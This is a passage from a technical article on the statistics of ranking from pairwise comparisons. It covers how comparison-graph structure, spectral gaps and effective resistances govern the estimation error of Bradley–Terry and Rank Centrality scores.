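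Shah and colleagues conjecture that the trace also gives the right order for the Bradley–Terry model and the other models in their class. For a fixed graph and very many comparisons, this follows from standard theory, because the covariance matrix of the MLE is then approximately the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The total squared error therefore lies between 4/n and 1/(γn) times the trace. With equal scores and 900 comparisons, it is about 0.18 for the complete graph and 0.66 for the path. The conjecture also covers smaller samples.

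### How the error grows with the number of options

The next table shows how Shah and colleagues' bounds on the total squared error grow with m when the scores stay within fixed limits. Every entry should be divided by n. The last column gives the order of the trace.

| Graph | Lower bound | Upper bound | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, star, complete bipartite graph, constant-degree expander | m² | m² | m² |
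| Hypercube | m² | m² log m | m² |
| Square grid | m² | m³ | m² log m |
| Path, cycle | m³ | m⁴ | m³ |
| Two equal groups joined by one pair | m³ | m⁴ | m³ |

In a complete bipartite graph, the options form two groups, and each option is compared with every member of the other group and none of its own. A constant-degree expander is a sparse graph in which each option has the same small number of opponents, but every large group has many links to the rest. The paper says the unscaled λ2 of an expander is of order m. It is of constant order, because with one comparison per pair no eigenvalue of the Laplacian can exceed twice the largest number of opponents. The number of compared pairs in an expander is of order m, so λ2(L/n) is of order 1/m, as the paper states, and the mistake does not change the conclusion.

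For the hypercube and the grid, the two bounds don't match, and Shah and colleagues leave open whether these graphs are as good as the complete graph. If their conjecture is right, the hypercube is as good, but the grid is worse by a factor of order log m.

When a single pair links two groups, there are about m²/4 compared pairs in total, so the linking pair receives only about 4n/m² of the n comparisons. If its two options are equally good, the variance of their estimated score difference is about 4 divided by that number, or m²/n. An error in this difference shifts the estimated scores of all m options, half of them up and half down, so the total squared error is about m³/(4n), which explains the cubic growth.

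These orders matter most to someone who wants to add options without losing accuracy. If the number of options rises tenfold, keeping the same average squared error per option takes about ten times as many comparisons on a complete graph, a star or an expander. On a path or two joined groups, it takes at least a hundred times as many in the worst case.

### Simulations and crowdworkers

Shah and colleagues tested these predictions with simulated data from the Thurstone model. On the complete graph, the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. After they divided the error by m², the curves for different numbers of options converged, as the theory predicts.

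They then compared five graphs, averaging 40 runs for each setting. They drew the true scores in six ways, including four from the lower-bound proof, each designed to be hard for a particular graph. The complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, and the path and the two joined groups had the highest. (The paper's set-up description lists an expander instead of the star.) The errors for the complete graph and the star stayed proportional to m²/n even with the scores designed to be worst for them. The constant in front of m²/n was between 0 and 9, much smaller than the proofs suggest.

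The researchers also ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, or the distances between American cities. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of five graphs. For each estimate, they drew five workers at random, fitted the Thurstone model to their answers, and compared the result with the true values. The complete graph gave the best results and the path the worst.

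These experiments support the ordering of the graphs, but they don't test the exact rates. All three tasks also have correct answers, unlike a choice between two poems. Shah and colleagues warn that results on real data can differ from their predictions if the choice model is wrong, and they leave this question to later work. Wainwright, Courtade and colleagues have since studied a much weaker assumption about choices, which doesn't specify a curve such as G. They find that under this assumption, most graphs used in practice don't allow consistent estimation if the options can occupy any positions on the graph.

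Asking judges for numerical ratings instead of comparisons avoids the problem of a poor graph. If judges rate each option n/m times with noise of standard deviation σ, the total squared error is σ²m²/n, the same order as with the best comparison graphs. But ratings may be noisier. In seven further tasks with 100 workers each, Shah and colleagues asked some workers for comparisons and others for numbers, then converted the numbers into comparisons. The direct comparisons had a lower rate of errors or disagreements in six of the seven tasks, and workers made them faster in all seven. When workers judged the areas of circles, the error rate was 6% for direct comparisons and 17% for converted numbers.

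### Rank Centrality and the gap of a random walk

The term "spectral gap" has a different meaning in another well-known analysis of paired comparisons. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, estimate the scores from a random walk instead of by maximum likelihood. (This is Devavrat Shah, not the Nihar Shah who led the work on the bounds above.)

The walker starts at any option. Let d_max be the largest number of opponents that any option has. At each step, the walker picks each opponent of the current option with probability 1/d_max and moves there with probability equal to the share of comparisons between the two that the opponent won. Otherwise the walker stays put. In the long run, the walker spends more time at options that beat strong opponents. The share of time it spends at each option estimates that option's strength, exp(u_i), divided by the sum of all options' strengths.

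The method works because steps in opposite directions balance. If the shares of wins equal the true probabilities, the walker moves from i to j with a probability proportional to exp(u_j)/(exp(u_i) + exp(u_j)). Multiplying this by exp(u_i), the strength of i, gives an expression that is symmetric in i and j. So if the time spent at each option is proportional to its strength, the walker moves from i to j as often as from j to i, and the shares of time stay constant.

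The walk spends 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9 of its time at tennis players A, B and C. Taking logarithms and centring them gives scores of 0.33, −0.37 and 0.04, compared with 0.47, −0.47 and 0 for the MLE. The scores differ because the walk uses only the share of wins for each pair, so the eight matches between A and B count no more than C's two matches against each of them. *Spectral Methods for Ranking with Scarce Data* (2020) analyses a version that also weights each step by how often the pair met. This version gives 0.44, −0.51 and 0.07, which is closer to the MLE.

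The error bound of Negahban and colleagues uses the gap of a simpler walk, which moves to a randomly chosen opponent at every step and ignores the results. The eigenvalues of its transition matrix lie between −1 and 1, and the largest is 1. The gap, written ξ, is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the others. The larger ξ is, the faster the influence of the starting point fades. Negahban and colleagues call ξ the spectral gap of the Laplacian, but their "Laplacian" is this transition matrix.

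If each compared pair meets r times, the relative error of the estimated strengths is, with high probability, at most

C M^(5/2) · (d_max/d_min) · (1/ξ) · √(log m/(r d_max)),

provided that r is large enough. Here C is a constant, M is the exponential of the dynamic range, and d_min is the smallest number of opponents.

When every option has the same number of opponents, d, the two gaps differ by a factor of m/2. The transition matrix is then the identity matrix minus L/(rd), so the distance between its two largest eigenvalues is λ2/(rd), which equals (m/2) λ2(L/n). With unequal numbers of opponents, the distance lies between λ2/(r d_max) and λ2/(r d_min).

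But ξ also depends on the negative eigenvalues, so it can rank two graphs in the opposite order to λ2(L/n). On a star, the simple walk alternates between the centre and the other options forever. Its transition matrix has the eigenvalue −1, so ξ is zero and the bound is infinite. For ten options in two joined groups, ξ is 0.073, which is better than the star's value, although their λ2(L/n) is about one eighth of the star's. The same problem affects the path, the grid and the hypercube. It is a weakness of the proof rather than of the method, because the walk that produces the estimates can stay put and so does not alternate like this.

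The bound for Rank Centrality also grows faster as the spectral gap shrinks. It requires a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ξ², compared with 1/λ2(L/n) for Shah and colleagues' bound on the MLE. On a cycle with an odd number m of options, ξ is of order 1/m². For a given accuracy per option, the Rank Centrality bound then requires of order m⁵ log m comparisons and the MLE bound m³, while the trace suggests that m² would be enough.

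*Spectral Methods for Ranking with Scarce Data* instead gives a lower bound of mμ/(2M) on the gap of the weighted walk, where μ is the smallest probability that the sampling scheme assigns to any pair. This avoids the problem with alternation, but the bound is zero if even one pair has no chance of being picked, no matter how well the other pairs connect the graph.

Rank Centrality has its strongest guarantee on random graphs. With high probability, ξ is then at least 1/2, and the relative error is small after slightly more than order m log m comparisons, which is little more than the number needed to connect the graph. Negahban and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their error bound by more than a factor of order √(log m) when the dynamic range is fixed and nonzero. The constants are again very large, as the theorem requires an average of at least 640 log m opponents per option,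 which is impossible with fewer than about 5,500 options.

In practice the method works with far fewer comparisons. In simulations with 400 options, about 60 opponents per option and 32 comparisons per pair, Rank Centrality and the MLE had almost the same error, close to the Cramér–Rao bound, which is the smallest error an unbiased estimate can have. Ranking the options by their share of wins did much worse. Its error persisted however many times each pair was compared, because an option's share of wins also depends on the strength of its opponents.

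## How precisely can two particular options be told apart?

With enough data, the variance of an estimated score difference is approximately the effective resistance between the two options in an electrical network with one resistor per comparison. This resistance can vary widely between pairs in the same graph, whereas λ2 is one number for the whole graph. The m/(n λ2(L/n)) bound on the total squared error is a poor guide to the error in a single difference, which is what someone choosing between two responses needs to know.

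### The variance of one difference

Let Δ be a small change from the true scores. The log-likelihood changes by approximately g'Δ − ½Δ'FΔ, where g is its gradient at the true scores and F is the Fisher information matrix. This is largest when FΔ = g, so the error of the MLE is approximately F†g. Let d be the vector with 1 for option i, −1 for option j and 0 for every other option. The error in the estimated difference between i and j is then d'F†g. Since the covariance matrix of g is F, the variance of this error is

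V_ij = d'F†FF†d = d'F†d.

If all the scores are equal, F is L/4, so V_ij = 4d'L†d.

d'L†d is the effective resistance between i and j in a circuit where each comparison is a one-ohm resistor between the two options compared. If v_i is the voltage at option i, Ohm's law gives a current of n_ij(v_i − v_j) from i to j, and the total current out of i is entry i of Lv. When one ampere enters at i and leaves at j, the voltages satisfy Lv = d, so v = L†d, and the voltage difference between i and j is d'L†d. Since the current is one ampere, this difference equals the effective resistance, R_ij. With equal scores, the variance is therefore 4R_ij.

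For unequal scores, we can keep the network but give each comparison a resistance of 1/(p(1 − p)) ohms, which is 4 ohms between equals and about 21 ohms if one option is a 95% favourite. V_ij is then exactly the effective resistance between i and j.

### Series, parallel and extra comparisons

The variances of estimated gaps between options combine like electrical resistances. Resistances in series add. Similarly, if judges compare A only with B, and B only with A and C, the estimated gap between A and C is the sum of two independent estimates, so its variance is the sum of theirs. For resistors in parallel, the reciprocals of the resistances add. In the same way, two separate chains between the same options give two independent estimates of one gap, and their best weighted average has a precision (the reciprocal of the variance) equal to the sum of their precisions.

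In the tennis example, A and B met eight times and C played each of them twice. The direct matches between A and C have a resistance of 1/2 ohm, and the route through B has 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8 ohm. The reciprocals, 2 and 1.6, add up to 3.6, so the effective resistance between A and C is 1/3.6, or about 0.28 ohm. Between A and B it is about 0.11 ohm.

If we compute the factor p(1 − p) from the fitted scores, the standard error is 0.74 for the gap between A and B and 1.09 for the gap between A and C. An approximate 95% interval for A's lead over C runs from −1.7 to 2.6, so we can't tell from these matches which of them is better. The interval is rough because the formula assumes many more than twelve matches.

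Adding a comparison anywhere in the graph never raises a resistance. Han and colleagues prove this rule, known as Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, by comparing the two Laplacians. It also follows from the formula

R_ij = max (x_i − x_j)² / x'Lx,

where x ranges over all vectors that are not constant. To derive the formula, let v be the voltages above, so that x_i − x_j = x'Lv. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (x'Lv)² is at most x'Lx times v'Lv, and v'Lv = v'd = R_ij. The ratio is therefore never above R_ij, and it equals R_ij when x = v.

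The maximum is reached by the change in scores that moves the gap between i and j furthest for a given loss of fit. An extra comparison adds a squared term to x'Lx, so none of the ratios can rise, and neither can their maximum. The same argument works with F in place of L, so extra data never increase V_ij, although moving existing comparisons from one pair to another can increase it.

The formula also gives an upper limit in terms of the spectral gap. Adding a constant to x changes neither part of the ratio, so we can assume that x sums to zero. Then

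(x_i − x_j)² ≤ 2(x_i² + x_j²) ≤ 2 Σ x_k² ≤ 2x'Lx/λ2,

and hence R_ij ≤ 2/λ2. With equal scores, no standard error can exceed √(8/λ2).

This limit can be far too high. Suppose judges compare every pair within each of two groups of 50 options once, and also compare one pair that links the groups once. The largest resistance is 1.08 ohms: 1 ohm for the linking pair and 0.04 ohm within each group. But 2/λ2 is about 52, so the limit on the standard error is nearly seven times too high.

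In the other direction, a small λ2 guarantees that some pair has a fairly high resistance. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, uses the fact that the resistances of all pairs add up to m times the trace of L†. The trace is at least 1/λ2, so the average resistance is at least 2/((m − 1)λ2). The total squared error, measured by the same trace in the previous section, is therefore proportional to the average resistance, since the trace is (m − 1)/2 times that average.

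### Ten options and 900 comparisons

The next table compares four graphs, each with ten equally good options and 900 comparisons spread evenly over the graph's pairs. The last column gives the approximate chance of putting two options in the wrong order if one were better by 0.5, and so won 62% of comparisons between them.

| Graph and pair | Resistance | Limit 2/λ2 | Standard error | Wrong order |
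|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, any pair | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| Star, centre and leaf | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| Star, two leaves | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.28 | 4% |
| Two joined groups, same group | 0.009 | 0.156 | 0.19 | 0.5% |
| Two joined groups, linking pair | 0.023 | 0.156 | 0.31 | 5% |
| Two joined groups, different groups, neither in linking pair | 0.042 | 0.156 | 0.41 | 11% |
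| Path, neighbours | 0.010 | 0.204 | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| Path, two ends | 0.090 | 0.204 | 0.60 | 20% |

In the complete graph, each pair has 20 comparisons, so the direct route has a reciprocal resistance of 20. Each of the eight routes through a third option has two resistances of 1/20 in series, so its reciprocal resistance is 10. Longer routes add nothing because, by symmetry, the eight other options all have the same voltage and no current flows between them. The total is therefore 20 + 8 × 10 = 100, which gives a resistance of 0.01. Indirect evidence contributes 80 of that 100, or 80% of the precision.

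In the star and the path, each compared pair has 100 comparisons and a resistance of 0.01. These resistances add up to 0.02 between two leaves of the star and 0.09 between the ends of the path.

Neighbours on the path can be told apart as precisely as in the complete graph. In the two joined groups, options in the same group are slightly easier to tell apart than in the complete graph, because only one of the 21 compared pairs links the groups and all the other comparisons are within a group. The small λ2 therefore doesn't hurt a user who only needs to choose within a group.

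The table assumes equal scores, and unequal scores can change the standard errors considerably. If each option on the path scores 1 higher than the next, the standard error of the difference between the two ends rises from 0.60 to 0.68. If the same ten options are compared in a complete graph, the standard error of the difference between the best and worst rises from 0.20 to 0.66, almost as high as on the path, because most of the comparisons are now between options whose scores are too far apart for the results to be informative.

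### From the average error to single pairs

The formula for V_ij holds in the limit of very many comparisons on a fixed graph. Researchers have since tried to prove that resistance also governs the error with finite data and many options.

Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied designs in which every compared pair is compared k times. Their method estimates each score difference as the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, then fits the scores to these estimates by ordinary least squares. They measured the relative error of the estimated strengths, exp(u_i), after rescaling them to match the true strengths as closely as possible.

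For large k, they showed that this error is at most of order M√(R_max/k), up to logarithmic factors. M is again the exponential of the dynamic range, and R_max is the largest resistance when each compared pair is treated as a one-ohm resistor, however many times it is compared. They also proved that, for large k, no method can guarantee an expected error below order √(R_avg/k), where R_avg is the average resistance. A second version of their upper bound replaces R_max with R_avg and M with M², so it matches the lower bound except for logarithmic factors and the dependence on M. This supports Shah and colleagues' conjecture that the trace gives the right order of error, at least with many comparisons per compared pair.

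The resistance bound is much tighter than the earlier bound for Rank Centrality. With k fixed, the earlier bound grows as m² on a path, while the resistance bound grows as √m. On a star, the earlier bound grows as √m and the resistance bound stays constant. For two complete graphs connected by a long path, with a third of the options in each of the three parts, the earlier bound grows as m^3.5 and the resistance bound as √m.

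But the result needs a lot of data, because the required k grows with the number of compared pairs that can lie on a route between two options. That number includes every pair in a complete graph but only two pairs in a star. For 100 options in a complete graph, k must be at least of order 4,950, before logarithmic factors. The method also fails if one option wins every comparison with another, because the logarithm is then infinite. The error measure is a single number for all the options and depends mostly on the strongest ones, so it doesn't show how accurate a particular difference is.

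Chen bounded the ordinary MLE's error for each pair separately. The main term is of order √(c V_ij log(m/δ)), where δ is the permitted probability of failure and c is the exponential of the largest true gap between two compared options. Apart from c and the logarithm, this matches the Cramér–Rao bound for that pair. Like Bong and Rinaldo's bound, Chen's doesn't depend on the overall dynamic range.

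In simulations by Chen, this gave the MLE an advantage over Rank Centrality. The simulations placed up to 780 options in a line, with scores rising by 0.1 at each step, and compared only options at most ten places apart. With 780 options, the weakest option's strength was about 10⁻³⁴ of the strongest's. Rank Centrality could not calculate such small strengths accurately, even from the true choice probabilities, and its largest score error grew in proportion to the number of options. The MLE did not have this problem.

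### The compatibility condition

The formula for V_ij treats the log-likelihood as quadratic, although its curvature changes with the scores. Chen's theorem holds only if the resulting errors stay small. Each compared pair adds an error proportional to the square of the error in its own score difference, and this error spreads through the rest of the graph to other pairs.

Let B_ij be the main error term for options i and j. Chen's measure of the second-order error in the gap between k and l is

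Q_kl = Σ n_ij B_ij² |v_i − v_j|,

where the sum runs over all compared pairs and v gives the voltages when one ampere flows from k to l in the Fisher information network. The theorem requires Q_kl ≤ 4B_kl for every compared pair k and l. This is the compatibility condition. If we multiply every n_ij by the same factor, B falls as one over the square root of the factor and Q falls in inverse proportion to it, so the condition always holds with enough data. For a particular graph it can be hard to check, because one must know how current spreads through the whole network.

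A path shows that the second-order errors are not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose each option is better than the last by 1, and each neighbouring pair is compared 100 times. The MLE exaggerates each step by about 0.012 on average, because the log odds of an observed share of wins are biased away from zero. These biases all have the same sign, so they add up along the path, while the random errors partly cancel. Over 100 steps, the bias in the gap between the ends is about 1.2 and the standard error is 2.3. Over 1,000 steps, the bias is 12 and the standard error is only 7.1.

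### Comparisons only between nearby options

In some applications, people can compare only options that are close in some sense. Chen models this with m options in a line, each compared L times with every option up to r places away. To estimate the resistance between two distant options, we can divide the line into about m/r blocks of about r options each. Neighbouring blocks have about r² compared pairs between them, all in parallel, so crossing from one block to the next adds a resistance of order 1/(Lr²). The roughly m/r crossings along the whole line therefore add order m/(Lr³), and getting into the first block and out of the last adds order 1/(Lr).

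Once r is about √m, the distance between two options on the line adds no more uncertainty to their estimated difference than the limited number of comparisons involving each of them. For 10,000 options, comparing each one with those up to on the order of 100 places away is therefore enough to make distant options about as easy to tell apart as nearby ones. On a square grid, r only has to be of order √(log m).

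Chen's proof for the MLE requires more data than these resistances suggest. On the line, rL must be at least of order m log m, so for r = √m each compared pair needs at least about √m log m comparisons. Chen suspects that loose steps in the proof cause this requirement. Another method estimates the scores within overlapping blocks, then shifts the blocks so that their scores agree on shared options. For this method, Chen derives errors that are of similar order, apart from second-order terms, with as few as one comparison per pair. In simulations, its errors were very close to those of the MLE.

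### A bound without the compatibility condition

Han and colleagues removed the compatibility condition in October 2026. They show that, with probability at least 1 − 1/m², the error in the difference between options i and j is at most a constant times

√(M V_ij log m) + M(log m)²/λ2(F),

for all pairs at once. The first term depends on the pair. The second is the same for every pair and covers the second-order errors.

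The result applies to any connected graph with a fixed set of comparisons, even if some options meet many more opponents than others. It requires that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that outcomes are independent, that the dynamic range stays bounded as m grows, and that λ2(F) grows faster than (log m)². The theorem holds for all sufficiently large m, and the paper gives no value for the constant.

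The proof by Han and colleagues takes a single Newton step from the true scores, which gives the estimate u + F†g. The error of this estimate is exactly linear in the noise, and its variance for each pair is V_ij. Chen's proof followed a sequence of steps to the MLE, so it needed a condition to keep the errors from building up. Han and colleagues instead bound the distance from their one-step estimate to the MLE directly, by showing that the voltages produced by a unit current can't be far from their median at many options unless λ2 is small.

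In a graph where no pair meets more than once and λ2 is large, V_ij depends mainly on how often each of the two options is compared, and very little on which opponents it meets. Han and colleagues show that R_ij is then close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i is the number of comparisons involving i. It is at most (1 + 1/λ2)(1/d_i + 1/d_j).

If two options are compared a million times, we can estimate the gap between them almost perfectly, but the second term in the bound does not shrink when some other option is rarely compared. Han and colleagues give an alternative term, of order mV_ij for a fixed dynamic range, that does shrink in this case. It is useful only when V_ij is much smaller than 1/m, which requires each of the two options to take part in far more than m comparisons.

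### Where the spectral gap still matters

One design shows that a bound for all graphs can't omit the second term. Two central options each meet all the other m − 2 options r times but never meet each other. One centre has a score of log 2, the other −log 2, and the rest have 0. There are m − 2 routes between the centres, so the standard error of their difference is 3/√((m − 2)r). But Han and colleagues calculate that the MLE also overestimates the difference by about 3/(4r). Adding more of the other options reduces the standard error but not this bias, because each one still has only 2r comparisons and therefore an uncertain score.

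In their simulations with 2,048 options, the average error matched this calculation. It fell as 1/r up to about 200 comparisons per pair, the point where bias and noise contribute equally, and as 1/√r after that. Since λ2 is 2r in this design, the 1/r part corresponds to the spectral-gap term, so the bound is tight here up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem requires r to grow faster than (log m)², whereas an earlier result by Yang, Chen, Orecchia and Ma would require r to be of order m⁴(log m)².

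### When are normal confidence intervals valid?

The usual 95% interval is the estimated difference plus or minus 1.96√V_ij, with V_ij calculated from the fitted scores. It is valid if the random error is much larger than the bias. Under the same assumptions as before, Han and colleagues prove that the error divided by √V_ij approaches a standard normal distribution if λ2(F)²V_ij grows faster than (log m)⁴. The pair must be chosen before seeing the results, so the theorem doesn't cover an interval for whichever two options rank highest.

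The condition is hardest to meet when V_ij is small, so the intervals can fail for the options we can compare most accurately. In the design with two centres, m = 2,048 and r = 50 give a standard error of 0.009 and a bias of 0.015, so the nominal 95% interval would contain the true difference only about 64% of the time, even though the estimate is very accurate by most standards.

Han and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated random graphs with 8,192 options. For 20 of the options, they raised the chance of a comparison with any other option from 0.8% to 80%. The average error for pairs among the 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but the share of intervals that contained the true difference fell substantially. That share stayed close to 95% for pairs outside the group. Correcting for the bias might fix the intervals, but Han and colleagues leave this to future work.

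In a separate set of random graphs without such a group, intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time on average. Even so, the largest error over all pairs averaged 4.08 with 2,048 options and 2.31 with 16,384, although the true scores had a range of only about 3. An error bound for all pairs at once has to cover the worst of millions of differences, so it can be much larger than the error for a typical pair.

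Their last simulation used the real schedule of men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, with 1,076 players and 124,005 matches. Each player had between 21 and 1,503 matches. They fitted scores to the real results, treated them as the true scores, and simulated new results for the same schedule 1,000 times. The standard errors for pairs of players ranged from 0.095 to 0.638. The spectral gap gives the same upper limit for every pair, √(2/λ2(F)) = 0.99.

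For the nine pairs checked, four of which had never met, between 93.6% and 96.4% of the intervals contained the true difference. This is much better than the theory suggests, since λ2(F) is only about 2 and (log m)² is about 49. Even without its unknown constant, the second term of the bound is more than 3,000, while the second-order errors for these pairs averaged at most about a tenth of a standard error. For a real schedule, simulating results from the fitted scores is therefore a more useful check on the intervals than the bound, although it can't show whether the Bradley–Terry model itself is wrong.

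## What happens when some options are rarely compared?

If one option has only a few comparisons, λ2 is small, even though only the differences involving that option are hard to estimate. λ2 is also small if two large groups have only a few comparisons between them, and in that case the difference between any two options in different groups is hard to estimate. λ2 alone does not distinguish these two problems.

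### The cut bound

For any set S of k of the m options, cut(S) is the number of comparisons between an option in S and an option outside it. λ2 is the smallest value of x'Lx divided by Σx_i² over all non-zero vectors x whose entries sum to zero, so any such vector gives an upper bound on λ2. One such vector has the entry m − k for each option in S and −k for each option outside it, since these entries sum to k(m − k) − (m − k)k = 0.

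Comparisons between two options on the same side add nothing to x'Lx, and each comparison across the divide adds m². The sum of squares is k(m − k)² + (m − k)k² = mk(m − k). Therefore

λ2 ≤ m · cut(S) / (k(m − k)).

*Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs* (Osting, Brune and Osher, 2012) uses this bound in studying sports schedules. For a single option with d comparisons, the bound is λ2 ≤ md/(m − 1), barely more than d. The same argument applies to the Fisher information matrix F if each comparison counts as p(1 − p) instead of 1. In the men's tennis schedule from the previous section, the least active player had 21 matches, which limits λ2(F) to about 5.3 however often the others played.

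For a given number of crossing comparisons, the bound is lowest when S contains half of the options. With 100 options, a λ2 of 37 requires each option to appear in at least 37 comparisons, and any split into two groups of 50 to have at least 925 comparisons between the groups.

If any cut is small, λ2 must be small, but λ2 can also be small when no cut is small. For example, on a path of ten options with 100 comparisons between each pair of neighbours, the lowest upper bound on λ2 from any cut is 40, while λ2 is only 9.8.

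### One rare option or two separate groups

The next table compares three designs, each with six equally good options and 604 comparisons. In the first, judges compare every pair among five options 60 times and make four comparisons between the sixth option and one of the others. In the second, the options form two groups of three. Judges compare every pair within a group 100 times and make four comparisons between one option from the first group and one from the second. The third design spreads the comparisons evenly over all 15 pairs, about 40 each.

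| | One rare option | Two groups of three | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cut bound | 4.80 | 2.67 | 242 |
| λ2 | 4.75 | 2.62 | 242 |
| Smallest standard error of a difference | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Largest standard error of a difference | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| Pairs with a standard error of 1 or more | 5 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

In the first design, the rare option's four results don't affect the estimated differences among the other five options, because its own score can always be adjusted to fit those results. Without the rare option, λ2 for the other five would be 300. Adding comparisons between existing options never lowers λ2, but adding a new option with few comparisons can lower it a lot.

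In the second design, leaving out any one option doesn't solve the problem, and leaving out either of the two linking options even disconnects the graph.

The eigenvector for λ2 distinguishes the two designs. In the first, its entries are 1 for the rare option and about −0.2 for the others. In the second, they are close to 1 for options in one group and −1 for those in the other. An analyst who finds a small λ2 can therefore check this eigenvector before deciding whether the whole ranking is in doubt.

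The two cases also differ in how much a limit based on λ2 overstates the error. The previous section showed that every effective resistance is at most 2/λ2. For a single rare option in an otherwise well-connected graph, this limit is at most about twice the largest resistance. For two equal groups, it is too high by a factor of about m/2, because the cut bound on λ2 falls as the groups grow while the resistance of the link stays the same.

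### Four comparisons between two groups

To find λ2 for the two groups of three, we can use their symmetry. The eigenvector has some value a for the linking option in the first group and b for the other two, with the same values and opposite signs in the second group. The equation Lx = λx then becomes

208a − 200b = λa and 100b − 100a = λb.

Eliminating a and b gives λ² − 308λ + 800 = 0, whose smaller root is 2.62.

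Within a group, the direct comparisons between two options have a resistance of 1/100 ohm and the route through the third option has 1/50 ohm, so the effective resistance is 1/150 ohm. With equal scores, the variance is four times the resistance, and the standard error is 0.16. Between two options in different groups, neither a linking option, the resistance is 1/150 + 1/4 + 1/150, or 0.263 ohm, almost all of it from the four linking comparisons. The standard error is 1.03. Spreading the four linking comparisons over four different pairs would make little difference, since the cut bound would still limit λ2 to 2.67.

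An approximate 95% interval around an estimated gap of zero would cover winning probabilities from 12% to 88%. But the normal approximation is poor with so few linking comparisons. No other route connects the groups, so the MLE simply reproduces the observed share of wins in the linking pair:

- With probability 3/8, each side wins twice and the estimated gap between the linking options is 0, which is correct.
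- With probability 1/2, one side wins three times and the estimated gap is log 3, or 1.10. This raises one whole group relative to the other.
- With probability 1/8, one side wins all four and no finite MLE exists.

The 600 comparisons within the groups do nothing to prevent the last outcome. Moving ten comparisons from each pair within a group to the linking pair would reduce the standard error between the far members from 1.03 to 0.35, and would raise it within a group only from 0.16 to 0.17.

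### Lopsided results between groups

Now suppose the linking option in the first group beats the one in the second with probability 0.95, and scores are still equal within each group. The comparison graph and its λ2 do not change, but λ2(F) falls from 0.65 to 0.13. The next table shows how the winning probability affects the four linking comparisons.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | True gap | Standard error of the gap | Chance that all four results agree | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 1 |
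|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 12.5% | 4 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.15 | 32% | about 5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.67 | 66% | about 11 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.29 | 81% | about 21 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.03 | 96% | about 101 |

When the gap is large, p(1 − p) is close to e^(−gap), so each additional point in the gap multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7.

Twenty-one comparisons in which one option has a 95% chance of winning provide about as much information as four even comparisons, but they are less likely to produce a finite estimate, because the favourite wins all 21 comparisons 34% of the time.

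Lopsided results usually show which of the two linking options is better. If the better option has a 95% chance of winning each comparison, the weaker one wins most of the four comparisons less than once in 2,000 attempts. But the size of the gap remains uncertain, and we need it to rank the other members of the groups.

For example, suppose that the two other options in the first group are each 2 points worse than its linking option. Their true scores are then 0.94 higher than that of every option in the second group. If the favourite wins three of the four linking comparisons, which happens 17% of the time, the estimated gap is 1.10, and these two options are estimated to be about 0.9 worse than the second group. If the favourite wins all four, no finite MLE exists.

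This problem is likely to grow with the number of options. Bong and Rinaldo give the example of online games with very many players, where the best players are so much better than the worst that some winning probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

### Random designs

Many theoretical results assume an Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which every pair of options is compared with the same probability q. When the number of options m is large, the graph is almost certainly disconnected if q is below about (log m)/m and almost certainly connected if q is above it.

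We can see where this threshold comes from by counting options with no comparisons. An option has none with probability (1 − q)^(m−1), which is approximately exp(−qm) when q is small. The expected number of such options is therefore about m exp(−qm), which equals 1 at the threshold. For 1,000 options, the threshold is q ≈ 0.0069, or about seven opponents per option. Halving q raises the expected number of options with no comparisons to about 30, and doubling it lowers the number to about 0.001.

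At the same threshold, any two groups of 500 options have about 1,700 compared pairs between them. The weak points in a uniform random design are therefore single options rather than large groups.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that real comparison networks tend to form clusters and to have very uneven numbers of comparisons per option. In American college football, for example, teams play mostly within their own conference. Osting and colleagues studied the 2011–12 season and found schedules with the same number of games that would have given much more informative rankings. They conclude that the league could improve its rankings by arranging more games between conferences. Their method uses numerical differences between teams instead of only wins and losses, but its precision depends on the Laplacian in the same way.

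To allow for clusters and rare options, let each pair i and j be compared with its own probability q_ij, and let q_min be the smallest such probability. Suppose that every pair with one option in S and the other outside has probability q_min. The expected value of cut(S) is then k(m − k)q_min, so the cut bound limits the expected value of λ2 to m q_min, whatever the size of S. One option that is rarely compared with any other therefore gives the same limit as two halves that are rarely compared with each other, if the pair probabilities are the same. The two halves need many more comparisons between them in total to reach that limit, because there are more pairs with one option in each half.

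λ2 also has a lower bound of the same order once m q_min is large enough compared with log m. If we keep each selected pair with probability q_min/q_ij, the remaining pairs form a random graph in which every pair appears with probability q_min. Putting the discarded pairs back cannot lower λ2, so the bound for this graph also holds for the original one.

Han and colleagues use this argument to show when all the score differences become accurate at once. Their condition is that m q_min grows faster than (log m)², with a bounded dynamic range. The largest error is then at most of order

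√(log m/(m q_min)) + (log m)²/(m q_min),

which tends to zero. The required q_min is only slightly more than a factor of log m above the connectivity threshold, and the other pair probabilities can be as uneven as one likes.

Earlier results were more restrictive. According to *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (Yang and Ma, 2026), one earlier condition for the MLE multiplies the required q_min by the fourth power of the ratio between the largest and smallest pair probabilities. If the most common pairs are ten times as likely as the rarest, the required q_min is multiplied by 10,000.

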